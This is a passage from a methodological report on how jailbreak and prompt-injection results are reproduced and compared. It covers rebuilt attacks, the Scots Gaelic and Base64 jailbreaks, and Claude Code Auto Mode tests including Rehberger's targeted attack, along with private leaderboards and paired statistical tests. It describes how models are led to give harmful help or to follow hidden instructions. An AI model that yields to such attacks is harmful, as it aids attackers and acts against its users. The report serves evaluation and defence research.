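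Rebuilt attacks that scored above the published figure were not reviewed in this way, although four of them exceeded it by more than 10 points. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point rise for SATA-MLM partly to better retries, so the rebuilt version was probably a stronger attack than the original. Checking the high scores for errors as well as the low ones would have been a fairer test.

Some of the 5.9-point gap is chance. Suppose the original attack and the rebuilt one have the same true success rate $p$, and researchers test each on its own random sample of $n$ requests. The average absolute gap between the two scores is then roughly

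$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the 30 published rates as $p$, the formula gives an average chance error of 4.9 points for 50 requests (the common AdvBench subset), 3.4 for 100 (JailbreakBench's harmful set) and 1.5 for 520 (the full AdvBench set). The observed gap is therefore only slightly larger than the chance error for 50 requests, but about four times the chance error for 520. The formula overstates the chance error if both tests used the same requests, because the choice of requests then affects both scores similarly.

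Small samples also make a close match less convincing. With 50 requests and a success rate of 84%, the average of the published scores, two tests of the same attack could easily differ by 10 points. A rebuilt attack that was really 10 points weaker could therefore pass as a good copy. Very high success rates can also hide differences between attacks. Half of the published scores were above 90%, and two attacks can both score 100% even if one is much stronger.

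Because matching scores do not prove that the programs match, Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, and all four passed. The rebuilt ReNeLLM had nearly the same prompts and search procedure as the original, but its score was 13.5 points higher than the published one.

The 30 attacks are also a favourable sample, because Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which are both public. A paper that used its own unpublished requests would be much harder to check.

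### What the original code adds

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the average in the original papers was 77.0%. Access to the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points for GTA, which sets up a game-theory scenario over several turns, and by 5.3 points for EquaCode, which mostly fills in a fixed template.

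Fang and colleagues chose some of these five attacks for their large gains in the main test, so the five are not typical, but the full set shows a similar pattern. The 22 attacks with code scored 2.0 points above their published figures on average, and the eight without code scored 4.5 points below. Papers apparently leave out important details, such as default settings and the exact format of a prompt. Failing to reproduce a score from a paper's text alone is therefore weak evidence that the original score was wrong.

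The result also depends on which AI model is used for the rebuilding. When Fang and colleagues used a different model for the planning, the success rate of the rebuilt GTA fell from 100% to 46%. If that had been the only attempt, the claims made for GTA would have looked badly exaggerated.

### The same attacks on other models

A published score that can be reproduced under the original settings may not hold under others. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the matched test, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. Another attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, had a published success rate of 92% on GPT-4o, but its rate across the ten models ranged from 0% on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B.

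The newer GPT-5.1 stopped six of the attacks completely, but JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 94% of requests. TAP and JAIL-CON-CIT had almost the same published scores on GPT-4o, so those scores did not predict the difference between the two attacks on GPT-5.1.

### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Their example was the beginning of a response that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes how the StrongREJECT team sent GPT-4 the same request. The response began similarly, and at first the team thought they had replicated the result, but the rest was a list of vague steps, such as planning, collecting materials and testing, which would have been of little or no use to a bomb-maker. They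 concluded that the attack was "at best only partially successful".

Souly and colleagues reproduced the GPT-4 behaviour reported in the Scots Gaelic study but disagreed that it was a successful jailbreak. In their StrongREJECT paper, they describe GPT-4's responses as generally empty or incoherent. They list the study among those that put too much weight on whether the model refused and too little on whether its answer was useful.

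The blog post prints one full response and gives no new success rate, so it casts doubt on the 43% without providing a better figure. GPT-4 may also have changed between the two tests, although the similar openings suggest that it had not changed much in this respect. Nguyen and colleagues measured 2.7% for translation attacks, which also casts doubt on the 43%. They used Scots Gaelic and three other languages and counted the best of the four responses, but they tested three small open models and did not intend a replication.

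Souly and colleagues found similar problems with other attacks when they ran 37 jailbreaks on their 313 requests. According to Bowen and colleagues, many jailbreaks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. One likely reason is that a jailbreak can make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. GPT-4o normally scores 75% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but it scored below 15% when the team encoded the questions in Base64, as some jailbreaks do.

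These low scores seem to conflict with the close matches that Fang and colleagues found. The main difference is that Fang and colleagues used each paper's own definition of success, whereas Souly and colleagues applied a stricter one to every attack. A published success rate can therefore be repeatable and still exaggerate how much harmful help the attacker gets. However, the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because a StrongREJECT score is an average rating rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, and many of the target models differed.

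### Working code and data

Many attempts at reproduction fail before producing a score because the code is missing or does not run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model), all released between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run the code, spending up to four hours on each benchmark. Twelve of the 31 ran without changes, nine ran after repairs, three did not run, and seven had no public code. Chu and colleagues counted the better of the two attempts, so these figures are generous.

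The two researchers sometimes repaired the same benchmark differently. OpenAI had changed the commands in its Python library, and six benchmarks had not properly specified which version they needed. One researcher rewrote the outdated commands, while the other added code to make them work with the new library. Both versions ran, but Chu and colleagues did not measure whether their scores differed. Two papers could report results on nominally the same benchmark with different, undocumented changes to it.

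Chu and colleagues found public code for 87% of the benchmarks but only 44% of 382 non-benchmark papers on the same topics.

An earlier survey by Olszewski and colleagues covered nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those packages ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share that ran at 46% and adds that only 20% of the tested packages reproduced the published results, which would be roughly 8% of all the papers. Code-checking committees at several of the conferences had made no statistically significant difference to how often papers provided code or whether it worked.

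Code that runs may still fail to support the paper's claim. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, studied 104 papers on using language models to confirm security flaws in software, of which 59 had code or data that outsiders could access. In 30 cases, Chen ran the supplied test on a version of the software without the flaw, and in 20 of them the test still reported the flaw. Running the tests only on the flawed versions would not have revealed this. The equivalent check for a jailbreak benchmark is to give the judge responses known to be harmless.

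Software engineering studies, which often use the same commercial models, have been similarly hard to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and had code and data that looked complete, but only five could be run. None of the five gave fully matching results, though two seemed partly reproducible. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) looked for warning signs in 640 papers and found problems with code in 35.5% and with version information in 32.2%. Only 13.3% had no warning signs.

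### Commercial models that change

Even with working code, a rerun needs the same model, and the model's name may not be enough to identify it because companies often sell several versions, called snapshots, under one name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 53 of them, the description of the model was too vague to identify the exact version, and in nine more this was true of part of the work. None of these papers discussed the problem.

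Evertz and colleagues also measured how much the model version affects attack success. They gave each model a secret key, told it to protect the key, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% on the January 2024 snapshot. A useless defence tested on the November snapshot would therefore seem to cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds if the undefended model were tested on the January one. Other models changed less. The two GPT-4 snapshots had rates of 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

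Open models also come in different versions. Many people use compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. Evertz and colleagues tested two 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B from different sources, and the attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on one and 29.6% on the other. But a researcher can save and share an open model's files, which is impossible with a model that runs only on a company's servers.

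When a commercial model also serves as the judge, the scoring can change as well. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate-speech detection that named its model only as "GPT-4". One snapshot of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. A jailbreak judge whose detection rate fell this much would make every system it scored look safer. Souly and colleagues offer a version of their judge based on Gemma 2B, a small open model, partly so that researchers can keep using the same judge.

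OpenAI states that a model snapshot stays the same if users request it by its full dated name. Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice. Some older results still seem to be reproducible. The rebuilt PAIR attack scored within 2 points of its 2023 result, with GPT-4 as both target and judge.

Dated model names stop helping once a company withdraws the snapshot, because no one can rerun the experiment. A low score on the replacement could mean either that the original claim was wrong or that the new model is harder to attack. Fang and colleagues replaced some judges that were unavailable or impractical, including human judges for three attacks. They also replaced a helper model in one attack because they could not access its provider.

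Saved responses partly solve this problem. If researchers publish every response, others can score them again with a better judge after the model is no longer available, though they can't try new attacks on it. JailbreakBench does this for some older models. Chu and colleagues counted 1,803 saved responses there, 940 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. They object that anyone can download this material, which includes phishing instructions and defamatory articles, without seeing a warning.

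## Benchmarks whose items are not published

Most of the reproduction attempts described so far started from requests that anyone can download. Developers and testing companies also cite scores from tests they keep partly or wholly private. The owner can withhold any part of a test, and each missing part prevents outsiders from making a different check.

| What the owner withholds | What outsiders can't check |
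|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the requests are really harmful, and whether some are near-copies of others |
| Selection rule | What wider set the items represent, and whether the owner dropped inconvenient ones |
| Attack code and text | How strong the attack was, and whether a bug weakened it |
| Judge and its error rates | Whether the recorded successes and failures are real |
| System settings | Whether two different scores come from two different systems |
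| Per-item results | How wide the error bars should be, and whether two defences fail on the same items |

A published selection rule, like the one for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, partly makes up for unpublished items. Missing per-item results are harder to work around, even when the overall score is zero and looks unambiguous.

### The zero score for Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. In its manual mode, it asks users to approve individual commands, and they approve 97% of them. Auto Mode replaces these requests with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and also scans incoming material for injected instructions. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on most plans in August 2026.

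*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how well several agents resisted prompt injection in tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, before the change. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. The test also covered OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

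| System | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with Auto Mode | 0.00% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models without Auto Mode | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The upper limit on the true rate depends on what counts as one observation. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.5%. If runs of the same scenario always agree, the test has only 72 independent observations, and the limit is about 5%. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the limit is about 2.8%. We can't estimate the correlation from these results because they are all the same. The safer figure for a claim about new scenarios of the same kind is 5%.

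The comparison with OpenAI's agent has a similar problem, because the 42 successes against Codex with automatic review could come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. If they came from five, and the two agents were equally robust, there would be a 6% chance that all five scenarios went against the same agent, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With six or more scenarios, the difference would be significant. A table of 72 rows with no attack text would show how many scenarios were involved. The full-access result is clearer, because 137 successes must involve at least 14 scenarios.

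The test also provides little evidence of what Auto Mode adds. Attacks on Anthropic's models almost always failed without it, and a fall from two successes to none in 2,160 runs could easily be due to chance. Trajectory Labs used its own connection between the agents and the browser, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measure of the underlying models rather than of every safeguard in a deployed product.

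Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to every model tested. This treated the models alike, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Auto Mode or to the newer models. Anthropic did not report the attacks' success rate on Opus 4.7, which would have shown how strong they were at their best. It did disclose the software versions and reasoning settings, and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review.

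Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, agreed that Auto Mode was better than asking people to approve every step. But he asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result, and described a type of attack that he doubted any version of Auto Mode could stop.

A second outside test, by Apollo Research, was less favourable to the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate, across both hidden and shared attacks, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had been able to tune the classifier against the shared attacks,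 so the miss rate on the hidden ones alone may be higher.

### Rehberger's targeted attack

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode, less than two weeks after that mode became the default. He tested three variants five times each, and they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four successes out of five, and points out that the attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

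These figures are very imprecise. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs, and 28% to 99.5% for four in five. Pooling all 15 runs gives 38% to 88%, though this assumes that the variants are equally effective. Even the lowest limit, 15%, is well above 5%, so chance in a few runs can't explain the difference between Rehberger's result and the commissioned one. He called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

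The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured the average attack success rate (ASR) over a fixed set of attacks. Rehberger looked for an attack that worked and then measured how reliably it worked. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario and had succeeded in seven of ten runs, the overall ASR would have been 7 out of 730, or about 1%. The 0.5% and 5% limits apply only to the kinds of attack in the set, and a real attacker can repeatedly use an attack of another kind.

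Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his account, the company replied that Auto Mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic also says in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The 0.00% figure is therefore a poor reason to run the agent without other protection, such as isolation from sensitive files and limited network access.

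### What private tests disclose

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, describes its test of jailbreak safeguards in detail in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. It also uses 1,500 jailbreaks built from 67 mostly public techniques. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of them, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

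To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area, then tried the promising ones on 24 others. They ran a jailbreak on all 72 requests only if it passed both rounds. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The next table adds 95% Wilson intervals for the share of random combinations that were universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones |
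|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (5.0% to 8.0%) | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.1% to 2.8%) | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0% to 0.4%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 (0% to 0.4%) | 0 |

Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok by random search, and about $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower bound of $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. These estimates leave out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which were too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

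Timm and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, so readers can work out how strict the 75% threshold is. On 600 responses the team labelled, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. By the formula given earlier for judge errors, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to have an expected score of 75%. The real threshold is probably less strict for the most effective jailbreaks, since hundreds of them passed. Still, a model with a count of zero could be vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on half or more of the requests. Only one of the four models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in the labelled sample, so the judge's error rates on the other three are less certain.

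The public report gives the test dates, reasoning levels and output limits, but leaves out details of the successful jailbreaks. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic but would need the unredacted version to check the attacks, although the announcement calls the leaderboard a measure "anyone can check". FAR.AI offers the unredacted version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

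Gray Swan, an AI security company, withholds more about its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models by early December 2026 and uses 17 benchmarks whose items are private. Two of these benchmarks measure the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The rates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's front page gives no item counts or intervals beside these rates. The difference between 1.4% and 2.3% could easily be chance with 200 independent attempts per model, but not with 20,000. The front page does give a count for the separate benchmark for cheating by agents, which has 25 scenarios.

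Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with the company's own adversarial test (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in robustness, and readers need the separate rates to see this. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This reasonably represents a determined attacker, who can remove the filters from an open model, but a gap between an open and a closed model may come from the filters rather than from the models.

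MLCommons, an industry consortium, bases its jailbreak benchmark on a small set of requests. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5. Version 1.0, described earlier, has 264 requests. If a model gave unsafe responses to 29 of them, or 11%, the 95% interval for its unsafe-response rate would be about 8% to 15%.

Developers' model reports vary widely in what they disclose about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared three reports from around the start of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published attack success rates for each kind of environment, ranging from 0% to 78.6%, along with results for 1 to 200 attempts and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A relative improvement is the least informative of these, because an attack success rate that has halved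 might have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

A later VentureBeat comparison lists the tests behind Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, including an outside benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute and an internal set of 129 browser environments. Even if every attack in those 129 environments had failed, the upper limit on the true success rate would have been 2.8%. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connectors, which link the model to outside services. The two companies test different targets with different unpublished items, so readers can't tell from the scores which model is safer.

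### Who pays

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test and published the result itself, so it had an interest in the outcome, although it did not see the scenarios in advance. Gray Swan sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan's customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has raised $40 million from investors, according to its *Latest News*. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release models, helped Artificial Analysis write the list of risks its index draws on, and Gray Swan was one of the supporting partners.

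None of this shows that a score is wrong. Companies with money and access to unreleased models are the obvious customers for such tests, but a tester that gave them flattering scores would risk its reputation. Selective publication may be the larger risk, since a developer that commissions five tests can announce only the best result. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers judged external reviews of frontier models to be "far from independent".

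### Different tests of the same model

Several tests covered the same models, which allows a rough check on the private results. No attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 720 runs with Auto Mode. In *BrowseSafe++*, which had no Auto Mode and allowed up to 64 attempts per task, the attack success rate was 7.90% for goals that change something in an application. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that rate after 64 attempts would imply about 0.13% per attempt, and 720 runs would have a 40% chance of producing no successes. The two results are therefore compatible, although 0.00% and 7.90% would give readers very different impressions of the same model.

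Opus 5 also scored zero in Auto Mode. In the two public environments of *On Task, Off Track*, without Auto Mode, its first-attempt attack success rate was 1.4% against 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one, and 2.0% against 9.5% in the other. All three comparisons put Opus 5 ahead, although the gap between 1.4% and 2.1% could be chance. This agreement supports the private ranking better than another 720 runs of the same 72 scenarios would.

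FAR.AI found no difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on jailbreaks, and no universal jailbreak for either. The Trajectory Labs results differed clearly between the same two models, at least when Codex had full access. The two findings are compatible because a model can be good at refusing its user's harmful requests and worse at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested different generations of OpenAI and Google models, and both found OpenAI's harder to jailbreak. Gray Swan's success rate of 1.4% per attempt against an OpenAI model is consistent with FAR.AI's count of zero universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on one request in 70 adds to the success rate but is far from universal.

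### DeepSeek R1

In a widely reported test in January 2025, the networking company Cisco applied an automated jailbreak method to DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese reasoning model, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench. All 50 attacks succeeded. The 95% interval for that success rate starts at 92.9%, so the test was large enough to show that R1's safeguards were very weak against this attack.

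The sample of 50 requests was too small to show that R1 was the weakest model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 96% (48 of 50) in the same test, and a difference of two requests could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 26%, so the gap between it and R1 is too large to be due to chance.

CAISI, the US government centre, tested later DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, an updated R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This supports Cisco's conclusion about weak safeguards, but it is not a replication because the model version, requests and attack all differed.

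A model that is easy to jailbreak can still resist other kinds of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, that also included a DeepSeek model among the 13 tested. Attacks succeeded in no more than 8.5% of attempts against any model. These attacks used hidden instructions, so the low rate is no evidence that DeepSeek's models refuse harmful requests.

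### Reasons for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that developers can train on published items, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. Gray Swan gives this reason for keeping its benchmark items private. The concern is reasonable, because researchers have reused the same 50 AdvBench requests for years.

Keeping test items unpublished protects them less than it seems to when the model being tested is closed. Testers can usually reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, so the developer, who has the most reason to train on the items, receives all of them on the first run and could store them. An agreement not to keep or use the items would help, but outsiders can't verify that the developer honours it.

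The other argument is that the material could help attackers. This argument is strongest for working attack texts and the harmful responses they produce, and weaker for the requests alone, since AdvBench and HarmBench have been public for years. FAR.AI's building blocks came mostly from public sources, and according to the announcement, someone could find some of them in about fifteen minutes. But knowing which combinations work is valuable, because the expert's choices produced far more universal jailbreaks than random ones. Redacting the combinations is therefore easier to justify than redacting the requests or the results for each request.

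### Ways to make private tests checkable

One remedy is to publish a sample of the items and hide the rest. Readers can then judge the quality of the items, and a much better score on the public items than on the hidden ones suggests that a developer has trained on the public ones. This works only if the public items are a random sample. The prompt-injection competition produced a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks and released 95 of them. Those 95 all worked on an open Qwen model but not on any of the closed models. Releasing only these was sensible for safety, but readers could infer almost nothing from a closed model's score on them about its score on the other 2,584.

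Training on the public items is also hard to detect when there are few of them. With 100 public and 400 hidden items, and an attack success rate of around 10% on both, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.4 points. A developer could improve its public score by 6 points by training on those items, and the gap would still be small enough to be due to chance.

An independent host can keep the items from the developer and run the test itself, as Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research did, so the developer cannot tune to the items before the first run. Apollo's hidden set gave Anthropic useful evidence that its fixes worked on new attacks. Preventing selective publication also requires giving the host the right to publish every result, agreed before anyone knows the score.

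Auditors can make checks that no public release would allow. The competition's organisers share all their data with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, give developers the attacks on their own models, and run the full benchmark for others on request. An auditor with the items could look for harmless requests and near-copies, relabel a sample of responses, and rerun the attack. The public would still have to trust the auditor, and in this case and FAR.AI's, the test's owner decides who gets access. Readers also gain little unless the auditor publishes the findings, including the judge's error rates.

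The easiest improvement is to publish results for each item without its text. The benchmark's owner would replace each item with a code number and list the outcome of every run for every system. For the Auto Mode test, a table of 72 scenarios with ten outcomes per system would show whether the 42 successes against Codex came from five scenarios or forty. Adding the type of goal would show differences between harms that the average hides. Such a table would give attackers almost no help, but it can't show whether the scenarios were realistic or whether the judge was right.

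If a benchmark's owner publishes a dated cryptographic hash of the test file before testing, they can later prove that they did not change the file after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash. Once the owner releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The file should include the scoring rules and the judge's instructions as well as the items, since a change to any of these can alter the score. It should also contain a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could guess short items and check the guesses against the hash.

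The hash function MD5 would be a bad choice for a fingerprint, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 string. It is fine for finding duplicate attacks, which is how the competition's organisers used it. Even with a secure function, a fingerprint doesn't show whether the items are any good. An owner could also register several test sets and later reveal only the most convenient one, but registering them all in one public place would expose this.

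Publishing old items lets everyone carry out the missing checks eventually. The competition's organisers plan new rounds every quarter, and Gray Swan's tracker already draws on such competitions for its attacks. An owner could publish each old set once a new one replaces it, after giving developers time to fix the weaknesses it exposes. Outsiders could then examine the items and the judge, and confirm the fingerprint. By then, however, a company may have withdrawn the tested version of a commercial model, leaving outsiders only the saved responses to rescore.

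## How to compare defences

A fair comparison of two defences changes only the defence. Researchers should apply each one to the same model and keep the test items, attack budget, judge and system settings the same. They should also attack the undefended model, because a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that a defence works if the model already refused almost every request without it.

The attack texts are an exception. A text written to get past defence A may fail against defence B only because it wasn't written for B, so reusing it would favour B. Researchers should instead put the same effort into attacking each defence. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this for prompt injection. A language model rewrites the injected text in ten styles, then revises it based on the defence's response, within the same limits for every defence. An automatic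 procedure may still suit some defences better than others, so a low ASR does not prove that a defence is strong.

The same judge can make more mistakes on one defence than on another. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which a judge wrongly flagged more responses from models defended with circuit breakers than from ordinary models. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

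### Paired tests

Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 requests against defence A and on 6 of the same 100 against defence B. A test designed for two separate sets of requests gives a p-value of about 0.14, but it does not account for both defences facing the same requests.

The McNemar test uses only the requests on which the two defences differ, because a request that both block, or that neither blocks, is no evidence about which is better. If the defences are equally good, each remaining request is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. Let $b$ be the number of requests on which only A fails and $c$ the number on which only B fails. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the exact two-sided p-value is

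$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If A also fails on all six requests that B fails on, then $b=6$ and $c=0$, so $p=2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 0.03. If they share only five failures, then $b=7$ and $c=1$, and $p$ is about 0.07.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
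| 0 | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |

A paper that reports only "12% and 6%" could be describing any of these rows, which is the main reason to release the result for each item. A difference of one request also moves the p-value across the usual 5% threshold, so neither 0.03 nor 0.07 should be the only basis for deciding whether the defences differ.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much pairing can matter. It compared two versions of the same 100 attack prompts against one defence, but the same calculation applies when comparing two defences. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version succeeded 52 times and the other 28. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.0005. The exact paired test gave 0.000003, which implies that 26 prompts succeeded only in the first version and two only in the second.

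Pairing can also reduce the number of requests a test needs. Detecting the fall in ASR from 10% to 5% in the earlier example takes about 430 requests per defence if each defence is tested on a separate set. With a shared set, it takes about 160 if the new defence fails only on requests where the old one also fails, and about 430 if their failures are unrelated.

The McNemar test allows the two results on one item to be related in any way, but it assumes that the items are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation decisions by AI agents, therefore reports a separate test for each model instead of pooling its 45 scenarios across ten models. Suppose five models each give the six-to-nothing result above on the same six requests. Pooling them would give 30 to nothing and a p-value of about two in a billion, although the evidence comes from only six requests. Repeated runs of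 one request cause the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by calculating each defence's success rate on each request and comparing those rates.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose ten defences are equally good, with a true ASR of 10%, and researchers test each on its own 100 requests. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate on average:

$$10\%-1.54\times3\%\approx5.4\%$$

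The exact binomial calculation gives an average ASR of 5.7% for the best-scoring defence, so by chance alone it will seem to have almost halved the ASR. The worst will score about 15% on average, and an ordinary test comparing 6 failures with 15 gives a p-value of about 0.04.

Testing all ten defences on the same 100 requests reduces the problem, because an easy or hard set affects every score. If the results for any two defences have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score averages about 7%. Readers can't see the problem when a team tries ten versions of its own defence and publishes only the best.

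A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With three p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the threshold is 0.017 and only the smallest passes. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that is too large. All three pass in this example. Holm's version gives the same protection and never detects fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. *ObjexMT* (2025), which compared how well language models recognise the aim of a jailbreak conversation, applied Holm's version to 15 paired comparisons.

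The p-value of 0.03 in the paired example would not be significant after correcting for even two comparisons. Researchers who care about one comparison should therefore name it before the test. *SudoBench* ran 270 McNemar tests, enough to produce up to 13 or 14 significant results by chance. It argues that its main claims rest on many results in the same direction. That is reasonable, but several of those tests compare different conditions with the same baseline, so a baseline score that was high or low by chance could push them all the same way.

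Choosing the winner on one set of items and measuring it again on fresh ones fixes its exaggerated score, which a correction cannot do. In the example, the winner would average 10% on the fresh items, like the rest.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, made such a check on models rather than defences. Across 13 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average ASR of ten models, at 17%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23%. On new requests with little overlap with HarmBench, Claude's average was 22% and o1-mini's was 24% or 26%, depending on which of two conflicting tables is used for one attack. Claude's small lead could be chance, but o1-mini's original 6-point lead disappeared. Luck in the original ranking could explain this, but so could the different content of the new requests.

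Testing on new requests may not remove every unfair advantage. Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench and report that the attack success rate fell by 28 points on HarmBench and by 26 on new requests. If these figures are right, training on a benchmark also helps on similar items outside it. However, all 13 figures for one trained model on HarmBench are identical to the other trained model's figures on the new requests. One column may be a copying error, which would make the 26-point drop unreliable.

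### Combining datasets

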